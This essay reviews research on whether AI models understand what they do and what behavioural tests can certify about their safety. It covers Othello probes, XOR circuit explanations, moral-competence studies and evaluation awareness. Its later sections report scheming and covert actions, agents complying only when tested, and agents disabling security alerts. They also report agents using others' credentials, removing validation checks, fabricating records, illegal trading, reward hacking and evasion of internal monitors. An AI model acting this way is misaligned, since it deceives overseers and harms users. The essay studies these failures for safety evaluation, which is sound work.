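The best-known case of a recovered representation comes from the board game Othello. As Kumar and colleagues recount, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer only on sequences of legal moves and found that its activity encoded the state of the board. The corresponding intervention is to edit the activity so that a square appears to hold the other player's disc, then check whether the network's predicted moves change to match.

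A 2024 analysis then found that the network updates its board using a large collection of local rules. Under one of them, in effect, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The actual rule of Othello depends on whose discs are on those squares and what lies beyond them. So the network can represent the squares and still lack the general rule for updating them. The 2025 experiments with the inductive bias probe are consistent with this, since the Othello networks they tested often produced a wrong board that had the right legal moves.

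Language models seem to do arithmetic in a similar way. Kumar and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who found that models often rely on many heuristics, such as a rule that applies only within a certain range of numbers, rather than on one general procedure. They also cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating that a number around 40 plus a number around 50 is around 92.

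Kumar and colleagues treat such patchworks as a defect, but whether they are one depends on what the pieces cover. An estimate near 92, together with the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, is enough to give 95, and people who understand addition do sums this way. Problems arise where no piece applies or two pieces conflict. Looking inside the solver can suggest tests for these cases that nobody had thought of. For example, if a researcher finds a rule that works only in a certain range, a tester knows to try sums at the edge of that range.

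### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

All this assumes that researchers can tell which mechanism a network has. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the odd-or-even task for two bits.

There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. These give the same answers but have different intermediate steps, so they are different explanations of what the neurons do.

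Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then listed the ways of assigning logical steps to each circuit's neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activity. There were 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. Next they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

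Larger networks made the problem worse, with the median number of circuit explanations rising from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, much as extra tasks rule out reasoning shortcuts.

Some of these explanations may be compatible, since a redundant network can contain several circuits that are each sufficient on their own. Removing everything else can show that a circuit is sufficient, but the intact network may not rely on it. Méloux and colleagues therefore suggest stricter standards under which an explanation must also justify the parts it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because simplicity did not identify a unique explanation in their experiments.

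They also consider the more relaxed response of accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists already work with two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make identical predictions. This response is reasonable for an engineer, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether a solver represents digits or parities.

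These were toy networks, and large models may behave differently. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### How much translation to allow

Intervention experiments on larger networks usually need a translation between the network's activity and the steps of a proposed algorithm. The researcher runs the network on one input and translates its activity into the algorithm's variables. They then replace one variable with its value from another input, translate the result back into network activity, and let the network finish. The result counts as a match if the network's output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

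Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the translation can be as complicated as one likes. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly;
- every output is reachable from some state of each layer;
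- the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

The theorem holds because every input leaves a different state in the network, so a translation can work like a table that lists, for each state, which values to report and which state to put back to get the right output. This is a lookup table like Block's, but it is in the researcher's translation instead of the solver.

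The theorem shows only that such a translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether one could be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the person who isn't the giver. With a flexible translation, this algorithm fitted language models almost perfectly on new examples, even untrained models with random weights.

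The usual remedy is to restrict the translation. The strictest version ties each variable to particular neurons. A looser and more common version requires a linear translation, in which each variable corresponds to fixed directions in the network's activity. Requiring linearity restored a link between fitting the algorithm and being able to do the task. In the largest model, the fit improved as the model got better at the task and approached perfection only once training was complete.

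A linear translation would miss the features that some networks appear to store in non-linear ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow. A tester who limits the size of a black box has to make a similar choice. An untrained network is a useful control, much like the blind baseline. If a translation fits the untrained network as well as the trained one, the fit is not evidence of what training produced.

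Restrictions don't guarantee a single answer, either. The 159 mappings in the XOR network only labelled the activity of groups of neurons as 0 or 1.

### What a mechanism can show about understanding

Morrison and colleagues distinguish three attitudes to the algorithms that researchers attribute to brains and networks. Some researchers treat them as causal models, whose steps should correspond to real parts. Others treat them as useful fictions, like Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions but misdescribed the causes, and others as norms that specify the ideal answers. A discovered algorithm counts as direct evidence of how a solver works only under the first attitude.

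Even then, knowing how a solver works does not by itself show whether it understands. For Searle, no such discovery could establish strong understanding, because a circuit that tracks an Othello board is more symbol manipulation. Konigsberg, who holds that claims about understanding are claims about a process, has the most reason to look inside. The title of *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a more modest role for mechanisms, as indicators. Like a test result, an indicator can make understanding more or less likely without settling the question.

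A functionalist might reply that a network's internals matter only through their effect on what it would do. On this view, if every pixel of the skull is right, it doesn't matter how the network produced it. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection and answer that a network that represents a face's symmetry once is better placed to learn or invent other faces. The effects of changing the networks' weights make this plausible, but they do not measure how quickly either network would learn a second face.

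A functionalist can accept much of this answer, because the orderly network's advantage lies in what it would do after further training, and a functionalist can count that as part of its function. On this broader view the two skull networks probably differ in function, and a tester could check by retraining both, without looking inside either. Block and a strict functionalist would still disagree about solvers that behaved identically even after retraining.

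The disagreement matters less for representational understanding, which is by definition partly about internals. If an intervention that changes a 7 into a 5 also changes a later 11 into a 9, that is good evidence that the solver uses digits, provided that the translation was too simple to compute the sum itself.

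## When does a lack of understanding make a solver unsafe?

The parity solver ignores nearly everything about a digit, but it harms nobody as long as people only want to know whether the sum is odd. A solver becomes dangerous when its learned procedure and the intended task give different answers on inputs that occur in use. If the solver treats each input separately, the expected harm each time someone uses it is

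Σ P(x) × H(x),

where the sum runs over the inputs x on which the solver's answer differs from the intended one, P(x) is the chance that x comes up in use, and H(x) is the harm the wrong answer does. Understanding matters to safety only through its effect on which inputs belong in this sum.

### A table with every entry checked

Suppose a hospital stores the right dose of 12 drugs for each body weight from 3 to 150 kg, in whole kilograms, and two pharmacists check all 1,776 entries. The table gives the right dose every time without understanding drugs or patients, while a tired nurse who understands pharmacology can still misplace a decimal point. A lack of understanding is not a defect in a task like this, and the table's simplicity makes it easier to trust.

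The check works because the inputs are few, someone knows the right answer to each, and the table's answer never depends on earlier inputs, so it cannot contain a combination lock. Nurses must also enter the inputs the pharmacists had in mind. If a parent gives a four-year-old's weight as 40 pounds and the nurse types 40, the table returns the right dose for a 40-kilogram patient, about twice what the child should get if the dose is proportional to weight. Someone who knew what the number stood for would probably notice that a four-year-old doesn't weigh 40 kilograms. The pharmacists tested whether the table matches doses to numbers, which is only part of the hospital's task of treating the child.

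Designers can achieve the same kind of safety for AI agents by limiting what the agents can do or the situations they meet. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar agrees that this is possible, but he thinks it would sacrifice much of the agents' value and get harder as they become more capable. An agent that works across many kinds of software meets far too many situations for anyone to list, and written rules for it will always need interpreting.

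### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simple example of a solver that learns the wrong task. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal.

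No test in the training levels could have revealed the problem, because "get the coin" and "go to the far right" required the same moves in every level. Both also earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured the coin. High scores were good evidence that the agent could jump, since a clumsy agent would have scored lower, but they were no evidence of whether it was heading for the coin or the far right.

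An agent that keeps its skill in a new setting can do a good deal of damage pursuing the wrong goal, whereas one that loses its skill will often just get stuck. The remedy in CoinRun was easy, and moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels reduced the problem. But as in the T-shaped maze, someone first has to suspect which cue the agent is following.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes an experiment with language-model agents that shows a similar pattern. The models played an assistant at a financial company, and a prospective customer asked what data the company collects. The assistant had the details, but its instructions favoured sending people to the online privacy policy. Either response was defensible, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the details nearly every time.

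The researchers then removed the ambiguity. In half of the new runs, everyone involved wanted the details disclosed and the rules allowed it. In the other half, disclosure was plainly wrong, for instance because the legal team had found errors in the internal documents and the customer preferred to read the policy online. Claude often disclosed the details anyway. It was right in 71.5% of runs across both halves. If all its errors were wrongful disclosures, as its habit of disclosing suggests, it disclosed the details in 57% of the runs where it should not have.

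A tester who had seen only the ambiguous cases and the ones that called for disclosure would have found Claude's policy firm and acceptable. Nobody has traced Claude's habit to a coincidence in its training, so this may not be goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense. The tester still faces the same difficulty, because "disclose" and "disclose when appropriate" produce the same behaviour in every case she has seen.

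### Diagnosis without the picture

Medical benchmarks for AI models often combine a patient's history with a scan or photograph. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu et al., 2025) stress-tested six leading models on six widely used benchmarks. The models often chose the correct answer even with the image removed. Trivial changes to the prompt could also flip their answers, and some of their explanations were convincing but wrong.

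A solver that answers correctly without the image may be making a reasonable guess from the patient's age and symptoms, as a good doctor can. But among 1,000 patients whose histories all suggest pneumonia, 900 might have it and 100 might instead have a tumour that shows on an X-ray. A solver that reads only the history and always answers "pneumonia" would be right 90% of the time but miss all 100 tumours, which are the reason for taking the X-ray.

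The blind baseline in this invented example is therefore 90%. Removing the image shows how much of a benchmark a solver can answer without it, but not whether the solver uses the image when it has one. To test that, the tester should keep the history the same and swap in an X-ray that changes the right answer. A safe system should also point out when an image is missing, because failed uploads are ordinary in hospitals.

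### Acceptable answers for unknown reasons

Somebody can eventually establish the right answer about a sum or a tumour. Testing a model on moral questions is harder, because people disagree about many of the answers and a good answer can rest on bad reasons. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. One obstacle to testing for competence is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem.

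UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes the recommended tests. Testers should write questions that did not appear in the models' training, such as a case of artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. They should also vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, a lie to one's spouse is easier to excuse if it protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Monday rather than a Tuesday. A competent solver's judgement should change with the party but not with the day, while a solver that had learned surface associations might respond to both details or to neither.

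### Finding what matters in a messy story

Most published moral dilemmas make it easier for the solver to identify the morally relevant facts. They leave out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, use morally loaded words like "steal", and end with a question that makes the conflict obvious. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models depend on this help.

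One study compared six models with lay people, first on 12 published stories and then on 12 new ones with the loaded words taken out and irrelevant details mixed in. Both the models and the people listed the morally relevant features of each story, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what further information would help. In each experiment, nearly 600 assessors compared pairs of responses without expert guidance.

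On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than the lay people at any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three of the six models did worse at finding the relevant features. The published estimates imply that assessors would prefer a lay response to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 59% of the time, to Gemini 1.5 Flash's about 55% of the time and to DeepSeek V3's about 53% of the time. None of the six did significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions on the new stories.

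These differences are modest, and the new stories differed from the old in two ways. The models may have struggled with the clutter, or they may have done well earlier because they had read the published stories in training. The models were also compared with better-than-average human responses, because the researchers chose the best of several lay responses to each story but used each model's first. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people in the second experiment, so the assessors may not have rewarded expertise. All six models are now old, and Lazar, who co-wrote the study, thinks current systems probably reason about morality better than the median human.

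### Fine reasons, ordinary choices

A solver could find the relevant features and still act on something else. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared stated reasons with choices in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. In one, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford.

Kasat and colleagues scored the models' reasons on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for rules at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with roughly 20% in the human reference figures. The models also reasoned at nearly the same stage on every dilemma. They take this as evidence of "moral ventriloquism", in which a model learns from training to talk like a mature moral thinker without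 the moral development that such talk normally reflects.

That conclusion goes beyond the data. A person of principle would also appeal to principles in every dilemma, and a solver could understand without developing as people do. Kasat and colleagues concede that the highest stages closely resemble what companies train models to produce, which makes the argument partly circular. They also used other language models to score the responses, and their paper gives two conflicting ranges for how far the models depart from human norms.

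The mismatch between reasons and choices is more relevant to safety. The two were strongly associated overall, but some models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that seemed to belong at stage 3 or 4. The gap was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest in large models trained to reason at length. Even this result needs careful interpretation, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons. Someone at any stage can decide to steal the drug or not to, so assigning a stage to the choice itself takes a judgement that the theory doesn't supply.

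### The same dilemma in other words

Testers can check whether a solver treats like cases alike without deciding which choice is right. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that very small changes to the labels in a prompt could alter the moral preferences models showed.

Libert and colleagues built a larger test of this kind from three situations involving the company's data policy, a chemical leak, and a possible sale to a confused elderly customer. They worded each situation in five ways and raised the stakes in five steps, for example by making the leak threaten a school. They ran each of the 25 ambiguous combinations 100 times per model, along with 1,000 runs per situation in which one choice was clearly right.

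The four measures were whether verdicts stayed the same when only the wording changed, whether they moved steadily in one direction as the stakes rose, whether a model usually made the same choice in the same case, and whether it chose correctly in the clear cases. None of the nine models did well on all four measures in all three situations. At the same level of stakes, rewording changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points, and the largest change was above 50 points for eight of the nine models.

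The models did much better at responding to the stakes, with only five of the 27 combinations of model and situation scoring below 0.9 out of 1. So the models were sensitive to at least one morally relevant factor, as well as to morally irrelevant wording.

Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to such agents. Three scripted situations can't support so broad a claim. Where both choices are defensible, an agent that wavers between them may do nothing wrong in any single case, though it does treat people unequally. Libert and colleagues also allow for two explanations that fit their results equally well. A model might have a settled policy but make errors in following it, or it might have no policy apart from its responses to particular wordings.

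Instability is more worrying where one choice is plainly wrong. In an older test, an agent managing investments can trade illegally on inside information. Libert and colleagues repeated it with seven models, varying the temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs at the lowest temperature and 53.3% at a middling one. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B essentially never did at any temperature. Rewording the test scenario could shift the rate of illegal trading by up to 88.7 percentage points.

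### Defending a verdict

Teachers often ask follow-up questions to check whether a pupil has copied an answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) used this method with the same nine models on 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly preferred answer. After a model gave its verdict, a judge model identified the type of argument in the model's answer and asked the standard critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, one such question is how likely those consequences are. Two judge models then scored whether the replies were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

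Only 18.2% of the scored defences failed on any point, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. The models mostly failed by hedging, and clearly contradicted or abandoned their position in 2.1% of cases. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that, for these dilemmas, the results disconfirm the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, according to which an imitation of moral reasoning collapses once someone challenges its steps.

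The evidence counts against the idea that the solver has only memorised verdicts. It is weaker evidence against a solver that has absorbed an enormous amount of human argument, because such a solver could produce a decent defence as readily as a decent verdict. Claude and GPT-5.4 were also the two judges, although people settled their disagreements about failures and GPT-5.4 graded Claude about as strictly as Claude graded itself. The scoring also couldn't distinguish evasion from hedging that may have been a sensible response to a good objection.

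The two studies are more informative when compared. The coherence score below combines the four measures from Libert and colleagues, averaged over their three situations.

| Model | Coherence (0 to 1) | Largest shift from rewording | Defences that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.75 | 88 points | 11.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.73 | 55 points | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 99 points | 54.8% |
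| Llama 3.3 | 0.68 | 73 points | 50.6% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.67 | 46 points | 12.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.66 | 86 points | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 77 points | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.61 | 75 points | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 97 points | 1.0% |

Of the nine models, GPT-5.4 defended its verdicts best, but its verdicts were the least coherent. Models with more coherent verdicts tended to defend them slightly worse (a rank correlation of about −0.5), though with only nine models this could easily be chance. The two studies also used different tasks, one asking for opinions and the other for actions. Still, a tester who wants to know how an agent will act should not rely on how well it argues.

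### Is good conduct enough?

People mostly judge one another by conduct. Parents don't ask a babysitter for a theory of why children matter, and a swindler may understand exactly what his victims stand to lose and still cheat them. Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise moral reasons from the disposition to act on them, and points out that a person can have either without the other. He adds that someone who wants to behave better doesn't usually start by getting a doctorate in moral philosophy.

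This reply seems right about the aim. If an agent behaved well in every situation it would ever meet, a lack of moral understanding would make nobody less safe, and coherence would not matter for its own sake. In the data-policy situation, Claude scored 0.81 for coherence and GPT-5.4 only 0.41, but GPT-5.4 got essentially all the clear cases right and Claude got more than a quarter of them wrong. Someone worried only about clear mistakes should therefore prefer GPT-5.4 there.

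Nobody can observe an agent's conduct in every situation, and a person's good conduct is easier to extrapolate than a model's. A babysitter who has been kind for a year will very probably be kind next week, even if the parents phrase their instructions differently. Changing the phrasing sometimes reverses the choices of the models that Libert and colleagues tested. If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, inferring its future conduct from its past conduct fails altogether.

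Haas and colleagues largely share the aim of good conduct, since they value moral competence partly because it "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". That is an empirical claim, and none of these studies followed agents into real use to see whether the more competent ones caused less harm. The reason to expect less harm is that a solver guided by the features that matter should depend less on luck in a new situation. The dose table is never used in new situations, so the pharmacists' check is better evidence of its safety than any sign of understanding could be.

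## What can behavioural tests certify about safety?

Two pharmacists can certify a dose table because they can check every entry and the table gives the same dose whether a pharmacist is checking it or a nurse is using it. Nobody can check every input to an AI model, and a model's behaviour may depend on signs that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks what passing every test can then prove about alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as its designers intend.

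### What a passed test proves

The argument relies on three definitions.

- An evaluation regime is a finite testing procedure, such as a benchmark. It fixes a limited set of exchanges that the testers can observe.
- The signal is anything the system can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as a standard opening instruction. It need not appear in every test, and the system need not recognise it as a sign of testing.
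- The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis about the system that gives each possible test record the same probability. A hypothesis specifies what the system would do in all exchanges, including those outside the tests.

The theorem assumes that testers see behaviour only in a finite set of exchanges, that the hypotheses include systems whose behaviour can depend on the signal, and that two of the hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour elsewhere. Tests limited to those exchanges cannot determine which of the two is true. A system that complies in every test might comply everywhere or only under conditions that the tests share, and passing does not show which.

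The probability of a test record depends on what the testers do and how the system responds. Both hypotheses predict the same responses during the tests, so any given record is equally probable under both, and the likelihood ratio is always 1.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the tests, the grid's bridge always has blue guardrails. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky short cut when it sees too few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When the guardrails appeared only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also uses a small language model to show that a system like the second agent can exist, but does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

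### How much of this is new?

Much of the theorem restates what Moore proved about finite experiments in 1956. Its third assumption is almost the same as its conclusion, and the proof doesn't need the second. For example, a parity machine that fails after its millionth input passes any shorter test without responding to signs of testing. Adding such signs doesn't change the logic, because we can count them as part of the input, and a real request without them is then another untested input.

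A tester who draws questions at random from the whole range of inputs can generalise from a short test. But if every test question carries a sign of testing and no real request does, the tester has not sampled any real requests. The system could then fail on nearly every real request, and asking a thousand times as many questions of the same kind would not reveal this.

Santos-Grueiro also shows what would limit the problem. A system can behave differently in tests and in use only to the extent that what it observes differs between them. Suppose that half of a set of exchanges are tests and half are real, and that the best possible guess from everything the system observes is right with probability q. The frequency of any behaviour can then differ between tests and use by at most

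2q − 1.

If q is 0.5, there can be no difference, and if q is 0.55, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. (This simple form follows from the same reasoning as Santos-Grueiro's own limit, √(2I), where I is the information, in natural units, that the observations carry about whether an exchange is a test.)

More realistic tests therefore make a clean record stronger evidence of safety. But a limit of 10 percentage points gives little assurance about a harm that should happen less than once in 10,000 uses. Keeping the difference to one in 10,000 would require q to be no more than 0.50005.

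### Three agents with one record

Suppose a coding agent must not delete data that somebody still needs. In the tests, such data is always in a folder with a warning label, and three agents leave those folders alone. The first understands the rule and follows it. The second has learned only to avoid labelled folders. The third understands the rule as well as the first, but breaks it when doing so is convenient and there is no sign of a test.

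| Agent | Ordinary test | Test without the label | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Has learned the label | Complies | Deletes needed data | Deletes needed data without a label |
| Complies only when tested | Complies | Complies | Deletes needed data when convenient |

A tester can expose the agent that has learned the label by removing the label and mentioning in an email that a colleague needs the folder. If she makes enough independent changes, she may also work out which details the agent responds to. But the agent that complies only when tested will pass every altered test that it recognises as a test. An agent that understands the rule better won't rely on the label, but it could still comply only when tested. Understanding may even help it do so, since it has to know what testers want. This differs from the facsimile problem because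 the agent may genuinely understand the rule.

Failures of understanding can cause trouble even without such selectivity. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent interpreted this as covering monitoring notifications too, and disabled security alerts.

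### Do models respond to signs of testing?

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a collaboration with OpenAI, studied scheming, the covert pursuit of goals a developer did not intend. Training against scheming might remove it or teach a model to hide it better, and the test results could be the same either way.

After two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, were trained to reason about written rules against deception before acting, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test samples for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The share of samples in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

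Recognising a test matters here only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research used counterfactual tests on o3 and found that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less likely, so some of the fall in covert actions may have come from recognising the tests. The published rates suggest that this part was small, because the extra mentions of being evaluated amount to 2.2% of o3's samples, while covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points. This comparison would understate the effect if o3 often recognised tests without mentioning it. The models also sometimes misbehaved after correctly guessing a test's purpose.

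The mentions also rose from 2.0% to 20.6% of samples in a separate OpenAI training run aimed at capabilities. That run included no safety training, so training against scheming was not the only cause.

By 2026, AI models commonly recognised when they were being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American ones within a few months. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June report on the model's testing, the model did not always put such awareness into words, so counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss much of it.

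A later Anthropic measurement uses the model's internal activity instead. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each test transcript, and a judge scores how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that treating it as a test is connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema objects, these percentages do not show whether treating the situation as a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A tester needs the model to behave the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. This property is called evaluation invariance, and a model could have it even if it recognised every test.

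Anthropic had estimated how much recognising a test affected an earlier model's behaviour by damping the internal states associated with being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the result in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Damping modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had little effect on other tests. The model may have been behaving better because it recognised tests. Alternatively, it may spot misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, which it would also do with real requests.

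Apollo Research, an outside tester, discounted its own results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because of this doubt. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon also found much more evaluation awareness than before. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* concludes that the effect of this awareness remains unclear, with evidence in both directions.

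### When tests make a model look worse

In a study that OpenAI drew on in December 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that six models followed warnings less often in a safety test than in similar real programming work. Infobae reports that the difference was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

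The likely reason is that many of them misread the purpose of the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warning, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The cases in which models guessed right may also have been easier, and the test cases matched real ones only roughly. Even so, testers can't assume that an evaluation-aware model's score is too high.

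### Predicting new behaviour from old

An observer can predict more by making assumptions about how a system chooses. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts as if it had a causal model of its world and chose the decision with the best average result according to that model. They also assume that the model is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where observers have watched the agent, and that observers can see the result it is trying to achieve. They then work out which decisions the agent could make in a new environment.

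In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments to maximise the number of patients who recover. Of the patients seen so far, 40% have healthy blood pressure. All of them recover with treatment 1, and half of them recover with treatment 0. Doctors now want to use the system for patients taking another drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

The observations show what happens to the 40% whose blood pressure would have been healthy anyway. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment once the new drug had changed their blood pressure. The system might expect treatment 0 to cure all of them and treatment 1 to cure none. The recovery rate it expects from treatment 1, minus the rate it expects from treatment 0, would then be

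0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4.

At the other extreme, it might expect treatment 1 to cure all of them and treatment 0 none, which gives

(0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8.

The system could therefore prefer either treatment, and an observer can't rule out either one. In cases like this, if a share p of patients already have healthy blood pressure, and their recovery rates are r₁ and r₀, the lower limit is

p(r₁ − r₀) − (1 − p).

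When this is positive, the observer knows that the system will not choose treatment 0. With the recovery rates above, that happens when p exceeds two-thirds. Past behaviour is thus a better guide to a new environment when the conditions there were common in the old one.

Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range of decisions it might make. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if observers know only that something about blood pressure will change, no amount of past behaviour lets them rule out any decision.

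The method also depends on knowing the agent's goal. If the agent pursues a substitute, such as its own idea of health, observers can still derive wider limits on what it will do in the new environment if they know how closely the substitute tracks the result they can see. If they know of no connection between the two, they can't derive any limits from past behaviour. An agent that complies only when tested poses this problem, because observers can't tell from its record what it wants when there is no test.

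### What tests do support

A single failure disproves the claim that a system never fails, whatever information the system had about the test. OpenAI gives auditing agents extensive computing power to search for such failures. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed validation checks that blocked them and fabricated records without telling the user.

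The absence of failures proves much less than a failure does. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a honeypot, a situation where a system could apparently do harm undetected, can show that the system is misaligned but can't provide robust evidence that it is aligned. They argue similarly that a successful attempt proves a model has a dangerous ability, whereas a failed one may mean only that the testers didn't get the best out of it. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain kind. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

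Tests can also estimate how often a behaviour occurs, if the testers state which cases the estimate covers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports rates of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the testing company Gray Swan recorded rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that large is good evidence that the models differ in those scenarios, but weaker evidence about other work, since 25 scenarios cover little of what people ask models to do.

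If testers draw cases at random from real use, a clean record puts a likely upper limit on the failure rate. After 3,000 independent cases without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, as long as the system behaves in testing as it would in use. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million cases without a failure.

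Finally, tests can refute a particular rival explanation. If the coding agent still complies after the warning label is removed, that refutes the hypothesis that it relies on the label. Refuting the hypothesis that it complies only when tested requires cases that it cannot distinguish from real work, which OpenAI has found hard to make. Even in simulations built from real conversations, small inconsistencies in the simulated tools' responses can reveal that the model is being tested, and newer models may recognise a test setting that earlier ones took for real work.

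### Combining tests with other evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart identify two assumptions that safety cases for AI models often rely on. The first is that a model probably can't do harm with an ability it doesn't show in tests, which the GPT-4 Turbo result calls into question. The second is that warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does. They object that the signs and the ability could emerge together, or that the gap could be too short for testers to notice. Their companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), argues that regulators should make developers state and justify such assumptions, and that development should stop if developers can't.

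Monitoring a model in use adds evidence about real requests, so it avoids most of the gap between tests and use. But monitoring may catch harm only after the harm has begun, and only if the monitor can recognise it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers instructed it to. The card treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection and warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

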